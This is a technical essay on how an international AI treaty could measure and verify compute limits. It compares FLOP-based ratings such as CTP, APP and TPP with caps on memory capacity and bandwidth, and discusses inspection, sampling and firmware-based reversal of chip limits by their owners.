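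The US government dropped the formula after the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate export controls, agreed on a replacement in December 2005. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) says that CTP was hard to calculate and no longer ranked computers correctly. It also says that CTP overrated cheap clusters of ordinary processors relative to specialised supercomputers, partly because it counted operations on short numbers, which could double a machine's score. The Bureau added that the aggregation method made the formula needlessly complicated, "with no offsetting benefit to national security".

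Some of these faults had nothing to do with how CTP added processors together. But a companion manual, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), adds that some calculations required proprietary details of a computer's design, and that experts could disagree about the result even with those details. Rival governments would find these problems harder to tolerate than a single licensing office did.

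The Bureau had also considered formulas that included memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, but rejected them because they raised problems of definition or required even more proprietary data. This objection is weaker now for a single chip's memory, since manufacturers publish its bandwidth and the Bureau has defined the term. It still applies to the links in a large cluster, whose bandwidth depends on how the owner built the cluster.

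The replacement, adjusted peak performance, adds up the speeds of all the processors, multiplying each by 0.9 if it is a specialised "vector" processor and by 0.3 if it is not. It has no sliding discount for connections. Instead, it works as a largest-linked-group rule, with the type of network as the boundary. According to the Bureau's guide, exporters had to add up all the machines in a cluster if a proprietary high-speed network joined them, but counted only the fastest single machine if the network was a standard one, such as Ethernet or InfiniBand.

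The guide's examples show how much that boundary mattered. A Cray supercomputer with 4,096 ordinary AMD processors scored 6.39, far above the licensing threshold of 0.75. An Ethernet cluster built from processors of the same speed, four to a server, scored 0.00624 no matter how many servers it had. The Bureau could accept the cluster's low score because it wanted to concentrate on specialised supercomputers, and China was already building large clusters from ordinary parts.

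An AI treaty could not use the 2006 rule to decide which chips to count together. That rule would treat the 144 chips that DeepSeek connects with InfiniBand to serve a single model as one server of eight chips.

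## Are memory specifications less ambiguous than FLOP ratings?

The US government gave up its 1991 formula for rating computers partly because experts could disagree about a machine's score even when they had all the design details. A treaty that measures arithmetic speed would have a similar problem, because every accelerator has several speeds. Manufacturers usually give only one figure each for memory capacity and bandwidth, which is an argument for capping memory instead, although those figures are also more ambiguous than they seem.

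### One chip, many speeds

An accelerator's speed depends on the kind of numbers it multiplies. The H100 does 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. A chip's speed can also differ greatly between formats of the same length, such as 8-bit integers, which are whole numbers, and 8-bit floating-point numbers, which use some of their bits to record their scale.

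Manufacturers also choose whether to advertise dense or sparse speeds. Qualcomm (2025) says that its ratings usually refer to dense operations, which it considers the true performance of the hardware. NVIDIA publishes both. The H100's sparse rating is twice its dense one, which makes conversion easy, but that ratio no longer holds for every chip. At 4 bits, NVIDIA rates the DGX B300, a server with eight B300 chips, at 144 PFLOP/s sparse and 108 PFLOP/s dense (one PFLOP/s is 1,000 trillion operations a second), so the sparse rating is only a third higher. At 8 bits, DigitalOcean labels the server's 72 PFLOP/s as sparse, and the dense rating is half that.

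Manufacturers don't always say whether a FLOP rating is sparse or dense. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps public notes on supercomputer hardware, had to assume that the 50 PFLOP/s NVIDIA advertised for Rubin was sparse, because NVIDIA had described it only as the speed for inference. NVIDIA now marks that figure as sparse and gives 35 PFLOP/s as the dense speed for training. An inspector who had assumed the 50 PFLOP/s was dense would have overstated the chip's dense speed by 43%.

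### What TPP corrects

Total processing performance (TPP) avoids some of these problems by counting only dense speeds and multiplying each by its bit length. This works well for the H100, which scores almost the same at 16 bits (990 × 16 = 15,840) and 8 bits (1,979 × 8 = 15,832).

Multiplying speed by bit length to get TPP gives less consistent ratings for newer chips. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* gives that chip's dense speed as 4,500 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 13,500 trillion at 4 bits. Halving the bit length triples the speed, so the TPP rises 50%, from 36,000 to 54,000. Rubin has the same TPP at 8 and 4 bits but less than half as much at 16.

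| Chip | Number format | Dense operations per second | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16-bit floating point | 990 trillion | 15,840 |
| H100 | 8-bit floating point | 1,979 trillion | 15,832 |
| B300 | 8-bit floating point | 4,500 trillion | 36,000 |
| B300 | 4-bit floating point | 13,500 trillion | 54,000 |
| B300 | 8-bit integer | About 300 trillion | About 2,400 |
| Rubin | 16-bit floating point | 4,000 trillion | 64,000 |
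| Rubin | 8-bit floating point | 17,500 trillion | 140,000 |
| Rubin | 4-bit floating point | 35,000 trillion | 140,000 |
| Rubin | 8-bit integer | 250 trillion | 2,000 |

The integer speeds come from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* and from an earlier copy of NVIDIA's Rubin specifications in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years*. NVIDIA cut back 8-bit integer arithmetic in the B300 in favour of 4-bit numbers. On Rubin, two formats of the same bit length differ in speed by a factor of 70, and multiplying by bit length can't correct for the difference.

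The choice of number format would change how many chips a treaty lets an owner keep. MIRI's arithmetic threshold is a combined TPP of 253,440. An owner could keep four B300s under it if inspectors used the 4-bit speed, seven with the 8-bit floating-point speed, and 105 with the integer speed. The treaty text on the If Anyone Builds It website gives the TPP formula without specifying a format. It also defines an H100-equivalent in two ways, as 990 trillion operations a second at 16 bits or as a TPP of 15,840. The two definitions match for an H100, but a Rubin chip is about 4 H100-equivalents by the first and nearly 9 by the second.

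A good definition would remove most of this ambiguity. If the parties agreed to use the highest dense TPP in any format, the B300 would score 54,000 and Rubin 140,000. The parties would still have to agree on the underlying speeds. Tom's Hardware lists the B300's dense 4-bit speed as 15,000 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of 60,000. The 11% difference may reflect versions with different power limits.

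### Counting the operations in a training run

The MIRI draft treats precision differently when it counts the total operations in a training run. It uses the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

Suppose a developer does 10^24 operations, the draft's limit for training, on 8-bit numbers. If two 8-bit operations are equivalent to one 16-bit operation, the run has only 5 × 10^23 16-bit-equivalent operations. It still counts as 10^24 because the higher number counts. Each operation on 32-bit numbers might count as two, in which case the developer would reach the limit after 5 × 10^23 operations.

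Operations on shorter numbers therefore count as much toward the limit as operations on longer ones. Sixteen H100s would take two years to reach the limit of 10^24 operations using 16-bit arithmetic, but only one year using 8-bit arithmetic, even though their TPP would be the same.

If the higher figure is used, nobody has to agree on how to convert operations below 16 bits, because the actual count always applies. Inspectors would still need a record of how many operations the developer did in each format, and a single run can mix several formats. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* lists technical ambiguities in FLOP accounting among the limitations of FLOP thresholds.

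### How many gigabytes a chip has

A capacity figure depends on the definition of a gigabyte, though not on the format of the numbers. A decimal gigabyte is 10^9 bytes, while a binary gigabyte is 2^30 bytes, which is 7.4% more. Software often reports memory in binary units but labels them "GB". Chen reports that the weights of one model he tested take up 15.23 decimal gigabytes, or 14.18 binary gigabytes.

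Published memory figures can be hard to interpret, as the B300's show. NVIDIA gives the chip's capacity as 288 GB, so eight chips should have 2.3 TB. The reseller Dalco's page *NVIDIA DGX B300* lists that total for the eight-chip server, but NVIDIA lists 2.1 TB. SemiAnalysis says that each chip has 268 GB of usable memory, which would explain NVIDIA's total if the remaining 20 GB were reserved or disabled. But 288 decimal gigabytes are also about 268 binary gigabytes, so the two figures could describe the same amount of memory in different units.

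The design of the memory suggests that some of it really is unavailable to software. Manufacturers normally size memory layers in binary units, so a 24-gigabit layer holds 24 × 2^30 bits. Eight stacks of twelve such layers would hold 288 binary gigabytes, or 309 decimal ones. If software can use only 268 binary gigabytes, about 7% is unavailable.

The same question affects MIRI's threshold of 1,280 GB. If each H100 has 80 binary gigabytes, or about 85.9 decimal gigabytes, fifteen of them have 1,288 decimal gigabytes. Under a strictly decimal definition, an owner would have to register fifteen H100s, although MIRI meant to exempt sixteen. Negotiators could avoid this by writing the limit in bytes.

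Other discrepancies have less to do with units:

| Hardware | Lower figure | Higher figure | Difference | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 141 GB | 144 GB | 2% | The rating is below the total for six 24 GB stacks |
| B200 and GB200 | 180 GB | 192 GB | 7% | Usable or installed memory, and different versions |
| H100 | 80 GB | 94 GB | 18% | Two versions with different numbers of stacks |
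| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, all memory | 49 TB | 75 TB | 53% | Less memory for the general-purpose processors |

For the GB200, which contains Blackwell chips like the B200, Tom's Hardware lists 186 GB and Wccftech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra GB300 GPU* lists up to 192 GB. A difference this small can matter near a threshold. Seven 180 GB chips total 1,260 GB, which is below MIRI's limit, but seven 186 GB chips total 1,302 GB, which exceeds it.

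The H100's processor has connections for six memory stacks, but NVIDIA uses only five in the 80 GB version. A working sixth stack would add 16 GB, or 20%, so a treaty has to say whether a stack counts if it is present but disabled. Error correction can also reduce usable memory. On some older NVIDIA accelerators with GDDR5, turning it on took up 6.25% of the capacity. HBM stores error-correction data in extra cells that manufacturers leave out of the rated capacity.

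The largest discrepancy comes from which kinds of memory are counted. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Reportedly Cuts Vera Rubin Memory Capacity as HBM4 Costs Rise* describes a reported plan to cut the ordinary memory in each Vera Rubin NVL72 rack from about 54 TB to 28 TB. The rack's name and its 20.7 TB of HBM would stay the same. A treaty that counted only HBM would be unaffected, but one that counted both kinds of memory could not use the product name to determine a rack's capacity.

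Once the parties agree on which memory counts, most of these differences are small. Four B300s are below MIRI's memory threshold and five are above it, whether each has 268 GB or 288 GB. The arithmetic threshold could allow from 4 to 105 B300s, depending on the number format.

### How many terabytes per second a chip has

Bandwidth figures are less stable than capacity figures because manufacturers can change the speed of the data lines without changing the memory's capacity. NVIDIA revised Rubin's bandwidth several times before settling on the current figure. Windows Report's *NVIDIA Reportedly Reduces Rubin HBM4 Bandwidth Target Amid Supply Constraints* traces most of the changes. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server* gave a capacity of 288 GB when Rubin was first announced, and NVIDIA still lists that figure.

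| Date | Capacity | Bandwidth | Speed per data line |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 288 GB | 13 TB/s | 6.3 Gb/s |
| September 2025 | 288 GB | 20.5 TB/s | 10.0 Gb/s |
| January 2026 | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | 10.7 Gb/s |
| September 2026 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 9.4 Gb/s |

The last column assumes that Rubin had eight HBM4 stacks throughout, with 2,048 data lines each. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* gives the number of stacks. The highest bandwidth figure is 69% above the lowest. Under a treaty limit of 20 TB/s, the planned chip would have been legal in March 2025, illegal that September and legal again a year later. Anyone using an old copy of the specifications would still see 22 TB/s, which is 15% too high.

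According to SemiAnalysis, NVIDIA raised its bandwidth target for Rubin to catch up with AMD, and asked for line speeds well above the HBM4 standard, which its suppliers had difficulty reaching. At the standard 8 gigabits a second, Rubin's eight stacks would deliver 16.4 TB/s. Micron advertises an HBM4 stack with line speeds above 11 gigabits a second. Eight of those could deliver more than 22 TB/s, yet each holds 36 GB, the same as the previous generation. An inspector who counts the stacks therefore knows much more about capacity than about bandwidth.

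Firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip, can also change the speed of the lines after manufacture. In January 2020, AMD released new firmware for the Radeon RX 5600 XT graphics card that raised its memory bandwidth from 288 GB/s to 336 GB/s without changing the hardware.

Even the official figures for one product can differ. NVIDIA rates the B300 at 8 TB/s, which would give eight of them 64 TB/s, but lists 62 TB/s in its datasheet for the eight-chip server. A treaty would have to specify which figure applies, although they differ by only 3%.

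A memory bandwidth limit is also ambiguous if it doesn't specify whether read and write speeds are added together. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule defines interconnect bandwidth as the total in both directions. For memory bandwidth, it specifies neither a direction nor whether the figure is the rated peak or a measured speed. An HBM data line carries data in only one direction at a time, so an H100 can read at 3.35 TB/s or write at 3.35 TB/s, but can't do both at once. Counting both directions would give 6.7 TB/s, which is above the rule's ceiling of 6.5. The Bureau can't have meant this, because it names the H200, with its 4.8 TB/s, as a chip that qualifies. Rival governments would want a treaty's definition to specify whether both directions count.

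A measured speed would avoid arguments about ratings, but it depends on the software that the inspector runs. Chen's decoding tests reached only 27% of the H100's rated bandwidth, and decoding involves more than reading memory. On the same chip and model, the time per token ranged from 11.8 to 24.2 milliseconds depending on the software. An inspector who estimated bandwidth from these times could get estimates that differ by a factor of two. The parties would need to agree on a test program that does little except move data, and on how far below the rated speed its result may fall.

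### Counting stacks and measuring speed

Memory stacks are physical objects, so inspectors can count them, perhaps by X-raying the package. The number of layers in a stack is harder to see, because manufacturers can fit more layers into the same height by making each one thinner. To verify the layer count, inspectors could ask the memory maker for production records or cut open a sample.

Inspectors could also test capacity on a running chip by filling its memory with random data and reading it all back. Random data can't be compressed, so a chip that returns 80 GB correctly must have at least 80 GB of storage, as long as it can't send the data elsewhere. On an H100, writing and reading 80 GB would take about 50 milliseconds at full speed.

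Such a test gives only a minimum, because it would miss a stack that the owner had disabled, and an owner under a cap wants to understate the chip's memory. A cap requires a reliable maximum, which inspectors get by counting the physical stacks. If the package has five stacks of 16 GB, no change in software can make it hold more than 80 GB.

Bandwidth has the same problem but no equally simple solution. A speed test shows only the minimum a chip can do, because firmware could be limiting it. Inspectors could calculate a maximum by multiplying the number of data lines by the fastest speed the memory and processor are designed for. For an H100, the HBM3 standard's maximum speed would give 4.1 TB/s, 22% above the chip's rated 3.35 TB/s. This figure would be safe but unfair to an owner whose chip can't run its lines that fast. A more accurate figure would require design details that manufacturers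 may refuse to share.

Arithmetic speed is also difficult to inspect. Inspectors can easily count chips and identify their models, but the maximum speed depends on the processor's circuits, clock speed and power supply. Total training operations are even harder to inspect because past use leaves no physical trace on the chip. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations and memory accesses. But NVIDIA designed them for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware, so he considers them the weakest form of on-chip metering against a determined adversary. Counters of memory traffic would also measure the bandwidth an owner has used rather than the bandwidth available.

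### What a laboratory sample can confirm

A sample of the kind that laboratories may test under the January rule can confirm that the tested chips have the stated capacity and that they run at the stated speed with their current firmware. How much it reveals about the other chips depends on how many differ from the specification:

chance of missing every altered chip = (1 − share altered)^(number tested)

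If an exporter altered 1% of the chips in a large batch, a laboratory that tested 300 at random would have about a 5% chance of finding none of the altered ones. If it tested only 30, that chance would be 74%. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect a change made to every chip, but it can easily miss changes made to only a few.

Sampling also can't show whether an owner will change the chips later. That depends on how the manufacturer met the limit:

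| How the chip meets the limit | Could the owner reverse it after inspection? |
|---|---|
| Fewer memory stacks or fewer layers | Only by repackaging the chip in a specialised plant |
| Stack disabled permanently in the hardware | Very difficult |
| Stack disabled by firmware | Yes, with new firmware |
| Data lines slowed by firmware | Yes, up to the speed the hardware can handle |
| Smaller modules of ordinary memory | Yes, by replacing the modules |
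| Arithmetic slowed by firmware | Yes, with new firmware |
| Fewer arithmetic circuits | No |

Manufacturers usually protect firmware with cryptographic keys, which make it hard for an ordinary customer to install a modified version. The keys give less protection in a treaty between states, because the manufacturer may be on the same side as the chips' owner. A government could order its own chipmaker to release firmware that removed a limit on every chip at once.

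Suppose a chipmaker slowed Rubin's data lines to 8 gigabits a second to comply with a limit of 16.4 TB/s. The chips would pass inspection, but a later update could restore 19.2 TB/s, a gain of 17%. An update could not add memory to a chip built with fewer HBM stacks. A limit on HBM capacity is therefore harder to reverse than a limit on bandwidth, if the manufacturer complies by leaving memory out.

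Ansari argues that treaty hardware should only have to reveal tampering, as in nuclear inspections, because no chip can be made completely tamper-proof. Inspectors could return to check the firmware, or use hardware that records every change to it. But the on-chip mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

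### Precision affects what the cap means

A more fundamental objection is that precision complicates memory limits too. The number of weights that fit in a gigabyte depends on how many bits each weight uses. In BDTI's *MemryX MX3 module*, the specification for a small accelerator module gives the capacity of the same memory as 84 million weights at 4 bits, 42 million at 8 bits or 21 million at 16 bits.

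The number of weights that fit within MIRI's 1,280 GB threshold depends on their precision. If the memory holds nothing else, it can store 640 billion weights at 16 bits, 1.28 trillion at 8 bits or 2.56 trillion at 4 bits. Lower precision also lets hardware read more weights a second. Sixteen H100s can read 53.6 trillion at 8 bits or 107 trillion at 4 bits. In practice the gains are somewhat smaller, but an owner who moves from 8 bits to 4 can still run a much larger model on the same hardware without breaking the treaty.

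A treaty that capped gigabytes instead of FLOP/s would not need to specify precision, but a model's precision would still affect how large a model the cap allows. Changing that precision doesn't alter the chip, so inspectors would have nothing physical to find.

Even so, the parties would agree on the count. Two rival inspectors examining the same sixteen H100s would both find 1,280 GB, even if their governments disagreed about how dangerous that much memory had become. They could disagree about the number for arithmetic speed, though. One might rate a B300 at 36,000 and the other at 54,000, and each could accuse the other of cheating.

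TPP also has the weakness that the objection describes. If models work nearly as well with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, an H100 becomes more useful without any change in its TPP. Gigabytes measure bits stored and TPP measures bits processed, so neither measures what developers can achieve with fewer bits. Gigabytes have the advantage that a byte is eight bits in every format, while a chip's TPP depends on which formats its designers chose to speed up.

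The reply persuasively defends memory as a unit for inspectors, but it doesn't show that a fixed cap would remain effective. Negotiators would have to revise the limit as precision fell, though precision has a floor of about one bit per stored weight unless developers compress the weights further or remove some. Going from 4 bits to 1 would at most quadruple the number of weights per gigabyte, and the models might lose too much accuracy long before that.

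Revising the cap would also affect running models differently from training them. Suppose the parties set the limit at 1,280 GB when owners store weights at 8 bits, then halve it to 640 GB when 4-bit weights become common. An owner could still hold about 1.28 trillion weights for a finished model. But for a developer who trains with Adam at 16 bytes per parameter, the largest model that fits would fall from 80 billion parameters to 40 billion. No single new limit would keep both maximum sizes the same unless the precision used for training fell at the same rate.
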